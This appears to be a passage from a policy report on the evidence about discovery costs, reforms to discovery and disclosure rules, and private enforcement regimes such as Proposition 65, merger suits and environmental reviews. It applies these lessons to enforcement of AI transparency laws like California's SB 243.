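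The business groups have two good replies. First, the Center's medians describe cases unlike theirs. Many of the lawyers in its sample worked alone or in small firms, and about a third of the cases concerned civil rights. A large company sued by someone with few documents faces a one-sided burden that the median does not show. Second, a settlement paid to avoid discovery does not appear in any count of discovery costs. The settlement formula implies the same thing, since little is spent on discovery when the threat of it produces an immediate settlement. The 2.8% figure only partly answers this objection, because it excludes cases that closed within 60 days and those that settled before any discovery.

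These replies show that the surveys could miss a serious problem among large defendants. But high costs in that group do not prove abuse, and the companies' survey did not cover whether the demands were legitimate.

Litigation costs rise more slowly than the stakes. *Litigation Costs in Civil Cases* (Lahav, Lee and Willging, 2010) found that a 1% increase in the stakes was associated with only a 0.25% increase in costs. On that estimate, a case with ten times as much at stake costs about 1.8 times as much, other things being equal. Larger cases therefore cost more in total but less relative to the amount in dispute. This matches the impression of members of the ABA Section of Litigation, 89% of whom thought costs were out of proportion in small cases, compared with 40% in large ones.

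Some scholars think the belief in a crisis is itself harmful. In *The Cost-and-Delay Narrative in Civil Justice Reform*, Reda (2012) named the belief that abusive lawsuits are burdening the courts with crippling costs. In *Producing Procedural Inequality Through the Empirical Turn*, Reda calls it a myth that has survived decades of contrary data, and argues that it helped justify changes that make it harder to bring a lawsuit or obtain evidence, including the Supreme Court's stricter tests for early dismissal and the 2015 amendments that put more emphasis on proportionality. These changes affect some parties more than others, since an employer accused of discrimination already holds the records the worker needs.

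Reda argues that the lawyers and judges with the most influence over the rules tend to have worked on the largest cases and, in good faith, take their own experience to be typical. That fits the survey results, since someone who spends a career on the most expensive 5% of lawsuits would find the medians unbelievable. It does not explain everything, because 61% of the plaintiffs' lawyers who answered the ABA Section of Litigation's survey also thought discovery was too expensive, and more than half of the respondents in private practice worked in firms of 50 lawyers or fewer.

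Costs can also keep people out of court. In the same survey, 82% said their firms turned away cases that were not worth the expense, and about 30% put the threshold at around $100,000. People with smaller claims may never sue, so a sample of closed cases misses them. Reducing discovery costs could help them, but doing so only by narrowing what they can ask for might leave them unable to win.

The evidence also comes mostly from federal courts, although Americans file most lawsuits in state courts, and the main surveys are 17 years old. IAALS, a research center at the University of Denver, reviewed 39 studies in its *Summary of Empirical Research on the Civil Justice Process 2008–2013* (2014) and warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from studies of different courts and procedures.

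### What this predicts for AI mandates

If AI mandates follow the same pattern, most disclosures, such as lawyers' certificates about their use of AI and developers' training-data summaries, will go unchallenged. The trouble will be concentrated in a few high-stakes disputes where the facts are complicated and one side holds most of the information.

A copyright lawsuit over training data would have all of these features. Intellectual property cases already cost 62% more than the Center's baseline, according to Lahav, and a developer's records are far larger than those of most authors who might sue it. A litigant who has to answer demands has a reason to keep its own modest. In 53% of the cases with electronic discovery that defendants' lawyers described to Lee and Willging, their client was both requesting and producing records. The imbalance in a copyright suit removes that check, because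 an author with one box of contracts has little to fear from retaliation. A large developer can also absorb the cost of a demand more easily than a three-person nonprofit can.

Under AI transparency mandates, evasion is likely to be at least as common as harassment. The developer usually knows what a disclosure leaves out, as Goodyear did, and lawyers on both sides of ordinary lawsuits complained more often about too little information than too much.

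These predictions would be wrong if most satellite disputes arose from small, routine matters, such as a missing AI certificate in an ordinary contract case. Complaints from industry would not settle the question, because large companies reported severe discovery costs in the same period that defendants' lawyers reported a median cost of $20,000 for an entire lawsuit.

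## Which reforms of discovery and disclosure rules worked?

To curb the cost of discovery, rulemakers can set in advance what each side must hand over, how much it may request, and by when. Or they can write a general standard, such as proportionality, and leave judges to apply it when someone complains. The evidence favors advance rules, particularly caps on requests and early deadlines, but only modestly, because no one has tested either approach by randomly assigning cases to it.

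### Standard disclosures at the start of a case

Under the ordinary federal rules, a company can stay silent about a damaging memo until the other side asks for it. The Mandatory Initial Discovery Pilot, which ran from 2017 to 2020 in the federal districts of Arizona and Northern Illinois, required both sides to answer a standard set of questions before sending any of their own, and to reveal information that hurt them as well as information that helped.

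Arizona's state courts have required broad disclosure since the early 1990s, so many lawyers there were already used to it. Lawyers in Chicago objected that the pilot moved costs to the start of a case, before a dismissal or a quick settlement could make the work unnecessary.

A narrower experiment began in 2011, when lawyers for employees and lawyers for employers agreed on a list of what each side should hand over in a dispute about a firing or similar decision. If a judge adopted the list for a case, both sides had to exchange the material within 30 days of the employer's first formal response. The package also included a model protective order, a court order that restricts what people may do with confidential documents.

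The first evaluation, Lee and Cantone's *Pilot Project for Discovery Protocols for Employment Cases Alleging Diverse Action* (2016), compared 477 pilot cases with 672 other employment cases. Lawyers filed discovery motions in 12% of the pilot cases and 21% of the others. The pilot cases ended no faster, but more of them seemed to settle. The researchers could not tell how often lawyers had exchanged the material, because few put it on the court record.

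A larger follow-up weakened the result. Cantone and Lee (2018), in *Initial Discovery Protocols for Employment Cases Alleging Adverse Action*, compared 869 pilot cases with 873 others. The pilot cases took longer (a median of 11.5 months versus 10.2), and the difference in settlement rates had nearly disappeared (48% versus 45%). Discovery motions were still less common in the pilot cases (22% versus 31%), but most of that gap came from requests for protective orders. In Connecticut, which supplied 64% of the pilot cases, the court usually issued the model protective order without a request.

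Motions to compel, which ask the judge to make the other side answer, are a better sign of a dispute over missing evidence. Lawyers filed them in 10% of pilot cases and 12% of the others. In Connecticut the figure was 14%. The pilot therefore usefully saved lawyers a routine filing, but it did little to prevent disputes over whether the other side was withholding evidence.

Data from the 1990s support the same conclusion. The Civil Justice Reform Act of 1990 required ten federal districts to adopt certain ways of managing cases, and RAND researchers compared them with ten other districts. *Discovery Management* (Kakalik, Hensler and colleagues, 1998) focused on 1,624 cases from 1992 and 1993 that had lasted more than nine months. In districts that made early disclosure mandatory, cases did not end significantly sooner. Lawyers did not work significantly fewer hours either, and the best estimate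 was that disclosure added eight hours of work.

One likely reason is that lawyers often complied in name only. They told RAND that about half of the mandatory disclosures were "pro forma". Motions about such failings were extremely rare in the dockets of more than 5,000 cases, although critics had predicted a flood of them. A lawyer who received an empty disclosure could still send an ordinary discovery request, and so had little reason to fight over the disclosure.

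RAND found one promising exception. Lawyers worked significantly fewer hours in the three districts that required early disclosure of information bearing on both sides of the dispute, the design closest to the later pilot in Arizona and Illinois. Kakalik and colleagues thought three districts were too few to generalize from. Lawyers who voluntarily disclosed early also worked about 14 fewer hours per case, but their cases were probably less contentious to begin with.

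### Utah's limits on how much each side can ask

Utah's Supreme Court did more than require disclosure. In November 2011 it capped the amount of discovery in nearly every civil case, after an advisory committee concluded that the state had copied federal rules designed for large, complex lawsuits and had made its courts unaffordable for many people. The cap depends on how much the plaintiff claims:

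| Tier and amount claimed | Written questions | Requests to admit facts | Requests for documents | Hours questioning factual witnesses | Time to finish factual discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1: $50,000 or less | 0 | 5 | 5 | 3 | 120 days |
| Tier 2: over $50,000 and under $300,000, or no sum claimed | 10 | 10 | 10 | 15 | 180 days |
| Tier 3: $300,000 or more | 20 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 210 days |

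Each side must also volunteer the evidence it may use at trial and describe what its witnesses will say. A party that leaves something out normally can't use it. Lawyers who want more discovery than their tier allows can agree to it or ask the judge for it, but either way they must certify that it is proportionate and that their clients have approved a budget for it.

The National Center for State Courts, a research organization that works with state judges, evaluated the change. It compared cases filed in the first half of 2011 with cases filed in the first half of 2012 and followed both groups until June 2014. Fewer than one in five defendants filed an answer, and most of the analysis covers only those cases.

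Lawyers seldom asked to exceed the caps. Both sides agreed to extra discovery in 0.9% of cases, and one side filed a contested motion for it in 0.4%. In the 64 rulings that followed, judges denied only four requests. In a survey, more than 90% of respondents reported staying within the limits, though only 19% of the lawyers contacted replied. Judges suspected that lawyers were often agreeing to extra discovery without telling the court.

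The caps coincided with more settlements and, outside debt collection, fewer disputes:

| Cases with an answer | Settled, 2011 | Settled, 2012 | Had a discovery dispute, 2011 | Had a discovery dispute, 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tier 1, debt collection | 18% | 19% | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| Tier 1, other | 30% | 43% | 6.2% | 1.7% |
| Tier 2, except family cases | 33% | 49% | 10.2% | 8.3% |
| Tier 3 | 38% | 56% | 18.3% | 10.9% |

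The settlement rate rose by 13 to 18 percentage points in the last three groups. The evaluators thought the new disclosures had given both sides enough information to bargain sensibly. Cases also ended sooner in every tier, although in most groups outside debt collection the difference appeared only about a year after filing.

The same data give two reasons to doubt that the new rules deserve all the credit. Settlements also rose in cases where the defendant never filed an answer, even though discovery hardly ever happens in such cases. In Tier 2, for example, they rose from 7% to 15%. The National Center for State Courts suggests that defense lawyers started negotiating earlier because they knew discovery would be limited, but the increase could equally have come from something unrelated to discovery. Outcomes for Tier 2 cases from 2008, before the change, were also closer to those of 2012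 than to those of 2011, so 2011 may have been an unusual year.

Utah was also digitizing its filings, reorganizing court staff and recovering from a recession when the rules changed. The evaluators did not learn whether lawsuits became cheaper, because they surveyed lawyers about costs only after the change. The committee had hoped that lower costs would encourage people to bring more small claims, but the evaluators found no such effect on the number of new cases.

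Some plaintiffs seem to have claimed more money to get more discovery. The share of answered cases in Tier 1 fell from 66% to 61%, and among injury cases it fell from 74% to 41%. The share of Tier 2 judgments below $50,000, the ceiling for Tier 1, rose from 31% to 48%, which also suggests that some claims were inflated. Lawyers rarely amended their claims later, so they had probably chosen the tier they wanted before filing.

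Disputes in small debt cases more than doubled. In 87% of these cases the creditor had a lawyer and the debtor didn't. Members of the advisory committee suggested that creditors' lawyers had begun to file standard motions demanding that debtors respond to requests to admit facts. Alternatively, debtors may have been asking for more information about the debts. The first explanation would fit a business that handles cases in bulk, since one lawyer had 307 debt cases close in three months. A form motion takes such a lawyer almost no work, while a debtor without a lawyer has to work out what it means.

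Many lawyers ignored the deadlines. They told the evaluators that they had finished factual discovery on time in 38% of Tier 1 cases, 25% of Tier 2 cases and no Tier 3 cases. Once discovery is complete, the rules require a certificate that the case is ready for trial, but the court received one in only 91 of the 1,543 cases that should have had one. Some lawyers phoned the court to schedule a hearing instead.

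A separate rule made discovery disputes quicker to resolve. A lawyer with a complaint had to describe it in no more than four pages, explain why the request was proportionate, and certify that the two sides had already tried to settle the dispute. The other side had five days to reply in four pages, and the judge then had to schedule a prompt phone hearing. Previously, a dispute could stall a case for months while both sides prepared longer written arguments. The rule began in one district in 2011 and covered the whole state from January 2013.

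Under the combined changes, lawyers raised their first discovery dispute about four months earlier in a case. The short procedure is a plausible reason, but the first district introduced it together with the tiers, so the evaluation can't separate their effects.

### Deadlines, caps and a judge's attention

RAND's research helps to separate the effects of these reforms, because federal districts used different combinations of them. *An Evaluation of Judicial Case Management Under the Civil Justice Reform Act* (Kakalik, Dunworth and colleagues, 1996) reports that the full set of reforms had little effect as districts carried it out. But it estimated that cases could be 30% shorter at no extra cost if the judge took charge early, set an early trial date and allowed less time for discovery.

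The 1998 analysis estimated that lawyers worked 15 fewer hours on a typical case, and the case ended about 55 days sooner, in districts that allowed a median of 120 days for discovery instead of 180. In districts that limited the number of written questions, lawyers worked about 16 fewer hours, but the case did not end significantly sooner. The 16-hour estimate is imprecise because only four of the 20 districts lacked such limits.

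When judges began managing cases early, the cases ended sooner, but lawyers worked more hours, apparently because they had to prepare for conferences and start discovery in cases that might otherwise have settled. The extra hours disappeared in districts where lawyers on both sides had to write a joint discovery plan. Early management shortened a typical case by about 104 days when combined with a plan and an early trial date, but by only about 29 days without either. The plans seemed to help most in complex and high-stakes cases, where the surveys of lawyers also found the highest costs.

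Kakalik and colleagues treat their estimates as an upper limit on what other courts could expect. Judges who set early trial dates may also push harder for settlement, so ordering a less active judge to set one might not have the same effect. Hours of work depended far more on the stakes and complexity of the case than on any policy. An earlier Federal Judicial Center study of 3,000 cases found that lawyers with less time for discovery finished sooner but conducted more of it.

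### The 2015 proportionality amendment

Congress and the federal courts can also try to limit discovery by telling judges what to consider. Since December 2015, the federal rules have defined discoverable information as relevant material that is "proportional to the needs of the case". Judges must weigh the importance of the issues, the amount of money at stake, each side's resources and access to the information, how much the discovery would help resolve the case, and whether its burden outweighs its likely benefit.

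The proposed "proportionality" rule for discovery drew 2,345 written comments. Plaintiffs' lawyers feared that it would deprive them of evidence, and defense lawyers expected large savings. Klonoff (2018), in *Application of the New “Proportionality” Discovery Rule in Class Actions*, tested those predictions on class actions, in which a few people sue on behalf of many and discovery is often enormous. He read all of the roughly 135 published class-action rulings on motions to compel through April 2018.

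He concluded that the amendment had made little difference, and he thought the old rule would have produced the same result in nearly every case. Judges kept citing older rulings, worked through the facts of each request and often told the two sides to negotiate or to start with a sample of the records. That isn't surprising, because the amendment mostly moved existing language to a more prominent place. All but one of its factors were already in the rules, and lawyers had been certifying since 1983 that their requests were not unreasonably burdensome.

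Klonoff calls his evidence "anecdotal rather than empirical". Published rulings can't show whether plaintiffs now ask for less, give up more in negotiations or decide not to sue at all. He had also served on the committee that wrote the amendment, and his reading of the cases supports the committee's claim that the change was only modest. A review of the cases by someone with no connection to the committee would have been useful.

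RAND tested another general standard, which required lawyers to make a good-faith effort to settle a discovery dispute before taking it to the judge. It found no significant effect on time, hours or satisfaction. But 19 of the 20 districts already had such a rule, and the analysis covered only cases in which someone had filed a motion, so it would have missed disputes that lawyers settled without one.

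### Should the requester pay?

Charging the requester is the most direct response to impositional discovery, since a lawyer gains nothing by imposing a cost that the client must reimburse. The federal rules have moved only slightly in that direction. Rulemakers narrowly rejected explicit authority for judges to shift costs in 2000, allowed it in 2006 for electronic records that are hard to reach, and added a general power to allocate costs in 2015. In their official note on the 2015 change, they warned judges not to shift costs routinely.

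*Discovery Cost Shifting* (Vail and Dahl, 2015) presents both sides of the debate over who should pay for discovery. Alex Dahl, the general counsel of Lawyers for Civil Justice, wants the requester to pay by default, with protection for people who can't afford to. He says the requester can best judge what the information is worth, whereas a judge hears one side call it vital and the other call it ruinous. Dahl compares the present system to a restaurant where diners don't pay and a third party has to decide whether each side dish is worth its price. He adds that the drafters of the original 1938 rules never considered who should pay, because discovery cost little when files were on paper.

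John Vail, a lawyer, opposes shifting the cost of discovery to the party that requests it. A human witness must answer questions without charging for the time it takes to remember, and Vail sees no reason why a corporation, whose memory is in its files, should be able to charge an opponent for searching them. He also worries that judges would develop the rules in disputes between giant companies and then apply them to ordinary people. He searched federal rulings from the previous two decades and found 304 that discussed cost-shifting, mostly about electronic records in cases with large businesses on both sides.

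Suppose the clinic with the $20,000 claim about a model card had to pay for the developer's $60,000 search. Its claim is worth only $2,000 on average, so it would never send the demand. But a patient with a claim worth $50,000 on average would also have to give up if the proof were in the same records. The charge grows with the size of the archive, so honest claimants would pay the most when their opponents keep the most records.

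Norris (2018), in *One-Way Fee Shifting After Summary Judgment*, worries more than Elliott does that a responder who could pass on its costs would inflate them. Under the settlement formula, if a developer could pass on a $60,000 search instead of a $20,000 one, an evenly split settlement would fall by $20,000.

Norris also objects to the compromise in the 2015 rules, which lets a judge shift costs in a particular case. Judges know too little at that stage to decide well, and the two sides must spend money on a separate dispute over who should pay and how much.

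Norris proposes a fixed rule that applies later, after discovery. If a judge dismissed the plaintiff's entire case at summary judgment, a ruling without trial, the plaintiff would pay the difference between the two sides' discovery costs. A clinic that spent $1,000 on discovery and lost at that stage to a developer that spent $60,000 would owe the developer $59,000. A plaintiff with good evidence would pay nothing extra, and a defendant would have less reason to inflate its discovery costs because it might have to cover them itself.

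The proposal would deter weak claims only if the plaintiff had enough money to pay. It would also punish a plaintiff who lost because the defendant had hidden the evidence. The family that sued Goodyear over its tire could have ended up paying for the search that failed to produce the tests. Norris doesn't address how often plaintiffs would be punished this way, and courts have no way to count evidence that stays hidden.

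Dahl says that charging the requester would do more to control costs than any other single reform. Vail replies that he knows of no evidence for this. In November 2015 the federal rulemakers shelved the idea indefinitely, so US federal courts have no results from a default requester-pays rule.

### Do advance rules beat general standards?

In theory, caps and deadlines limit in advance how much a demand can cost, without anyone having to prove a bad motive. A Utah defendant in a Tier 1 case knows from the first day that the plaintiff can send at most five requests for documents and no written questions. Five broad requests can still be expensive to answer, but the plaintiff can't threaten to send 50. A proportionality standard offers the same protection only to a defendant who is willing to pay a lawyer to argue that the requests are disproportionate.

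The studies support that theory more strongly for limits on quantity and time than for lists of required disclosures. RAND measured savings from shorter deadlines and caps on written questions but detected none from mandatory disclosure. The employment protocols reduced routine motions but did not speed up cases.

The best results RAND found also required someone to adapt the rules to the case, with lawyers writing a discovery plan and a judge setting a trial date. In all the successful reforms, someone set the limits before the expensive work began, either in a statewide table or at a meeting about one lawsuit.

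The comparison between fixed caps and general standards is less fair than it looks, because judges had little new to apply after 2015. A standard that barely changed could not have had much effect, so Klonoff's result is weak evidence about a stricter one. Utah introduced its tiers at the same time as it made proportionality the main principle and put the burden of proving it on the requester. Part of the improvement that seems to favor fixed caps may therefore have come from the standard.

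People can also get around fixed limits. In Utah, some plaintiffs claimed more damages to qualify for a higher discovery tier, and some lawyers probably agreed privately to exceed the caps. Those deals are mostly harmless because both sides consent. Inflated claims are worse because they let plaintiffs demand more discovery from opponents who never agreed to it.

The weak controls affect the studies in different ways. Judges volunteered for the employment protocols, and volunteers are probably keener on managing cases than their colleagues. That should have made the protocols look better, so their failure to shorten cases is more believable than a success would have been. However, some of the apparent slowness came from Connecticut. Elsewhere, the pilot cases had a median of 10.6 months, not significantly different from the comparison group's 10.2. In Utah's before-and-after design, any statewide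 improvement in 2012 would have counted in favor of the new rules.

No evaluation checked whether people obtained the evidence they needed. RAND asked lawyers whether the court had managed their case fairly, and about 90% said yes regardless of the policy. Utah's extra settlements may have been fairer because both sides knew more, as the evaluators believe, or claimants may have accepted less money because they could ask fewer questions. The court's data included the size of judgments but not of settlements, so nobody could tell which had happened.

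## What happens when private parties can sue over faulty disclosures?

Discovery takes place within an existing lawsuit, but some disclosure laws make a faulty disclosure itself a reason to sue. In private enforcement, people other than public officials bring the lawsuits, often with a right to recover their lawyers' fees. Three American regimes have long records of private enforcement: California's chemical warnings, companies' statements to shareholders about mergers, and federal environmental reviews.

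### California's chemical warnings

Proposition 65, which California voters passed in 1986, requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before knowingly exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that can cause cancer or reproductive harm. Very small exposures are exempt, but the business has to prove that its exposure is small enough. The penalty for failing to warn is up to $2,500 a day for each violation.

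Anyone can sue "in the public interest" after giving 60 days' notice, unless a prosecutor is already pursuing the case. The person who sues doesn't need to have been exposed to anything. They keep a quarter of any penalty and can recover their lawyers' fees.

About 40 private enforcers sent 5,398 notices under California's Proposition 65 in 2024, according to the National Law Review. CalChamber, the state's main business lobby, cites attorney general data in *Proposition 65* (2025) showing more than 890 settlements worth $26 million in 2022 and more than 1,300 worth $101 million in 2024. CalChamber does not say whether a few large settlements explain the increase.

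Most of the settlement money goes to lawyers. The California Attorney General's *Proposition 65 Settlement Executive Summary 2017* lists 688 private settlements worth $25.8 million, of which 76% went to lawyers' fees and costs and 19% to civil penalties. The state keeps three-quarters of the penalties, so it received about 14% of the total.

Settlements differ widely among enforcers. One law firm, Brodsky & Smith, settled 115 cases for a handful of clients at an average of about $16,000, and 91% of that money was fees. The Environmental Research Center, a frequent plaintiff, settled 60 cases at an average of about $89,000, and 51% was fees. A company might pay $16,000 to avoid defending a lawsuit, whatever the suit's merits.

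A high fee share doesn't prove abuse, though. If a lawsuit prompts a company to remove lead from a toy, the payment figures don't capture the main benefit. The summary warns against judging settlements by these numbers alone.

California has tried several times to screen out bad claims. Since 2001, anyone alleging a missing warning has had to certify that they consulted an expert and have a reasonable case, and to send their evidence to the attorney general. Since 2017, the attorney general has had to tell both sides if a claim appears to have no merit. Enforcers still sent more than 5,000 notices in 2024.

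One likely reason is that these checks stop only false claims, and many of the disputed suits concern real but minor violations. The California Assembly Committee on Judiciary's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026) describes the law as "plagued with abuse" by people seeking quick settlements, but adds that their suits do relate to actual violations.

The attorney general also reviews every private settlement and can object in court. In one case against Walmart, the office objected to the fees of lawyers who had sent more than 300 similar notices and collected at least $7.08 million in fees and costs, according to LexBlog. But the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Position on Review of Settlements* (2026) says that the office's silence about a settlement does not mean approval.

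Some settlements have made the public worse off. In an April 2025 letter, the California Attorney General (2025) condemned an out-of-court deal between the enforcer Blue Water Cosaint and the company Unicord. Unicord paid, and in return it could sell a product without any warning, even with more mercury than the original notice had alleged. The Attorney General called such agreements "an abuse of the statute".

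The legislature responded with AB 2577, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the text in CalMatters' *AB 2577* (2026), a judge can approve a settlement only if it serves the public interest. The judge will presume that it does if the company reduces the exposure or adds a missing warning. Judges can also approve the rest of a settlement while reconsidering the fees, whereas before they had to accept or reject the whole deal. According to California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2577 (Connolly)* (2026), nobody registered opposition. But the new findings apply only once someone has filed a lawsuit, so a judge still would not review a deal like Unicord's.

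A 2013 reform gave businesses a chance to fix their mistakes in four common situations: alcohol served on the premises, chemicals that form when food is cooked, tobacco smoke, and exhaust in parking garages. If a business corrects the problem within 14 days and pays $500 (now adjusted for inflation), the enforcer cannot sue it or recover legal fees from it. A business can use this protection only once for each exposure at each location.

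The reform sharply cut what senders could earn from a notice, since their share of the $500 payment is $125, but it did not end bulk notices. In 2024, enforcers sent 143 notices about alcohol warnings to restaurants in Santa Monica, and the National Law Review reports that only five ended with the $500 payment. Some owners may have missed the 14-day window or not understood the form.

### Did the warnings make anyone safer?

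The warnings seem to work mainly by embarrassing companies. In 2018 California updated its signs about alcohol and cancer, and the update was accompanied by news coverage and more enforcement. *Awareness of Alcohol and Cancer Risk* compared surveys from before and after the update and found no evidence that it made Californians better informed than other Americans.

Companies, on the other hand, dislike printing the word "cancer" on a product. Silent Spring Institute's *Companies quietly switching out toxic product ingredients in response to California law* (2025) reports on 32 interviews with people at large manufacturers and retailers. Of those interviewed, 78% said the law had led businesses to reformulate products, and 63% of the manufacturers said it had also changed what they sold outside California. The sample is small, but business leaders have little reason to overstate the benefits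 of a law that their lobbyists oppose.

Blood and urine measurements give a less clear answer. Knox, Schwarzman and colleagues (2024), in *Trends in NHANES Biomonitored Exposures in California and the United States*, tracked 37 chemicals in Americans. Levels generally fell across the country, whether or not California had listed the chemical. That could mean the law did little, or that companies changed their products everywhere, which would hide the law's effect in a comparison between states.

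After California listed bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in plastics, median levels fell 15%, while levels of a close substitute, bisphenol S (BPS), rose 20%. California has since listed BPS too. Nearly a fifth of all notices in 2025 concerned BPS, mostly in receipt paper and similar products, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Proposition 65 in 2026*. Private litigants helped fund Knox and colleagues' study with money they had directed to the Silent Spring Institute in place of penalties, although its findings do not clearly favor the law.

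Some companies have also escaped the warnings by arguing that they are compelled speech, the same argument xAI made against AB 2013. A federal court permanently barred the attorney general and private enforcers from requiring warnings about acrylamide, which forms when some foods are cooked, according to LexBlog. In June 2026 California agreed to a similar judgment on DEA, an ingredient in cosmetics, according to the National Law Review (2026). Both disputes depended on whether the science was settled enough for the state to force companies to give the warnings.

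### Merger disclosures

Before shareholders vote on a merger, the company must send them a document explaining the deal, and they can sue if it leaves out something important. By the early 2010s, such suits followed more than 90% of large US mergers. They usually ended with the company adding a few paragraphs to the document and paying the plaintiffs' lawyers, while the shareholders gave up their right to sue over the deal.

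*Confronting the Peppercorn Settlement in Merger Litigation* (Fisch, Griffith and Davidoff Solomon, 2015) tested whether the added paragraphs mattered. If the paragraphs contained bad news, more shareholders should have voted against the merger. The study covered 453 large mergers from 2005 to 2012 and found no significant effect on the vote.

Companies paid because a delay to a billion-dollar merger could cost far more than the lawyers' fees, and because the settlement protected them from later claims. Neither side had any reason to tell the judge that the new information was worthless.

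In January 2016, Andre Bouchard, the head of Delaware's business court, rejected one of these settlements, over the real-estate website Zillow's purchase of its rival Trulia. He warned that the court would no longer approve such settlements unless the new information was plainly important to shareholders and the protection for the company was narrow.

Lawyers responded by filing in other courts. Cain, Fisch and colleagues (2018), in *The Shifting Tides of Merger Litigation*, found that the number of suits fell at first and that Delaware's share of challenged deals dropped from roughly 60% in 2015 to about 10% in 2017. The share challenged in federal court rose to almost 90%. By 2018, shareholders were again suing over about four in five large mergers.

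The federal suits were even harder to police. *Mootness Fees* (2019), by the same researchers, describes how lawyers would sue, wait for the company to add some information, drop the case and collect a fee. No judge had to approve the fee because there was no class settlement. In 2019 Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Chicago, ordered lawyers to return $322,500 of these fees after finding the added information worthless, and appeals over that order lasted until 2024. Some law firms have since stopped suing first and instead send companies letters demanding changes and a fee.

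### Environmental reviews

The National Environmental Policy Act, in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to publish a detailed statement of a major project's likely environmental effects before approving it. Opponents can challenge an inadequate statement in court under a general law that lets judges review agency decisions. They must show that the project would concretely injure them, for instance because they fish in the river it would pollute. If they win, they can't collect damages, but the judge usually sends the agency back to do more analysis.

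How often people sue depends on which projects are counted. *Measuring the NEPA Litigation Burden* (Ruple and Race, 2020) estimated that about one in 450 decisions under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) ended up in court, but most of the decisions it counted were routine. Bennon and Wilson (2023) looked at 355 large energy and transport projects that completed a full environmental review between 2010 and 2018. Opponents challenged 64% of the solar projects and half of the pipelines in court. Discovery costs follow the same pattern, causing little trouble in most cases and a great deal in a few expensive ones.

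A lawsuit can delay a project even if it fails. The Breakthrough Institute, a research group that favors faster permitting, studied appeals court rulings from 2013 to 2022 and found that agencies won about 80% of the cases, which ended an average of 4.2 years after the agency's review or permit. A company paying interest on a half-planned pipeline may abandon it before then, so the leverage in these suits comes from delay rather than fees.

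The threat of a suit also gives agencies a reason to write too much, because judges can fault them for leaving something out but rarely for including too much. According to White House figures from 2020, the average final environmental impact statement was 661 pages long and took four and a half years to complete. Lawsuits only partly explain this, since some agencies are also short of staff.

In 2023 Congress limited environmental impact statements to 150 pages, or 300 for unusually complex projects, and generally gave agencies two years to finish them. Appendices don't count toward the limit, so an agency that fears a lawsuit can put its extra material in them.

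The Supreme Court went further in May 2025, in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*. An appeals court had blocked an 88-mile railway in Utah partly because its review, at more than 3,600 pages, did not adequately cover the oil drilling and refining the line would encourage. All eight justices who took part sided with the railway. The majority told judges to defer heavily to agencies on how detailed a review must be, and said agencies need not study the effects of separate projects. The ruling makes weak suits less useful for delaying projects, but it also makes it harder to challenge a review that does leave something out.

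Environmental groups defend these suits as public oversight. The defendant is the government, so without them the agency would be the main judge of its own work. Agencies lost about a fifth of the appeals in the Breakthrough Institute's sample, so not all of the complaints were pretexts.

### The case for private suits

Defenders of Proposition 65 argue that public officials lack both the staff and the will to enforce disclosure laws alone. Polsky and Schwarzman (2020), in *The Hidden Success of a Conspicuous Law*, note that officials had brought hundreds of suits under the law, while private parties had brought thousands. The 1986 ballot measure declared that state agencies had failed to protect the public. Polsky used to litigate these cases for the state, so she knows the limits of public enforcement firsthand, but she also has a stake in the law's reputation.

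Polsky and Schwarzman also argue that the benefits are easy to miss, because fees and lawsuits are simple to count but nobody records a company's decision to buy a safer dye. They credit the law with prompting further rules, such as limits on toxic metals in jewelry. They deliberately do not assess its costs, so their article can show that private suits did some good but not that the good outweighed the costs.

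A large number of private suits is weak evidence that public officials are neglecting enforcement, because an attorney general who ignores a restaurant's missing alcohol sign may be using good judgment. The argument for private suits is stronger for significant hazards that no single victim could afford to sue over, such as lead in a cheap toy.

### When suits become a way to get paid

Suing for the payment alone is profitable when an outsider can detect a technical fault cheaply, the plaintiff doesn't have to prove harm, and the defendant pays the plaintiff's lawyers if it loses but can't recover its own costs if it wins.

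| | Proposition 65 | Merger disclosures | Environmental reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider spot a fault cheaply? | Yes, with a laboratory test | Yes, by reading the document | Sometimes, though statements are long |
| Must the plaintiff show harm? | No | Rarely, before a quick settlement | Yes, a concrete injury |
| Who pays the plaintiff's lawyers? | The business | The company | The government, in some cases it loses |
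| What does the target most want to avoid? | Legal fees and penalties | A delayed merger | A delayed project |

The conditions reinforce one another. A lawyer who can test receipts from 200 shops, and doesn't need to find an injured customer at any of them, can send 200 nearly identical notices. If each shop expects to pay both sides' lawyers, many will settle. Environmental suits lack one of the three conditions, because the plaintiff must show a concrete injury, and only partly meet the other two. Their plaintiffs seem to want delay or a different decision rather than money.

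Fee awards and the right to sue without proving harm also make useful suits possible. No parent would pay a lawyer to sue over a $5 toy, so without fee awards only a prosecutor would challenge its maker. Requiring proof of harm would rule out suits over a chemical that might cause cancer 20 years later.

In the worst settlements, the lawyers got paid although nothing useful had changed. AB 2577 and the Trulia decision both address this by making a judge look at what the public or the shareholders received. The merger suits suggest that such a check works only if lawyers can't avoid it by choosing another court or settling privately. But the three regimes compared here are very different, and other differences between them could explain some of the pattern.

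### Which AI laws let private parties sue?

Most of the new AI transparency laws, including the EU's AI Act and the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois, leave enforcement to officials. Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, requires government agencies and health-care providers to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Only the state's attorney general can enforce it, after giving the alleged violator 60 days to fix the problem. California's AI Transparency Act, which requires large providers of generative AI to mark the images, video and audio their systems produce, lets the attorney general, city attorneys and county lawyers sue.

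The clearest exception is California's SB 243, a 2025 law on chatbots designed for companionship. Operators must say that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and must publish their procedure for handling users who talk about suicide. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for an injunction, lawyers' fees, and the greater of their actual losses or $1,000 per violation.

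SB 243 meets two of the three conditions. Anyone can check whether a chatbot identifies itself or whether the procedure is online, and a plaintiff who wins can recover lawyers' fees. The main protection against suits brought for money is that plaintiffs must show an injury. If courts accept a user's annoyance at having been misled as an injury, a lawyer could gather hundreds of users and claim $1,000 for each. If courts require serious harm, the law will mostly help people such as the parents of a child who was hurt.

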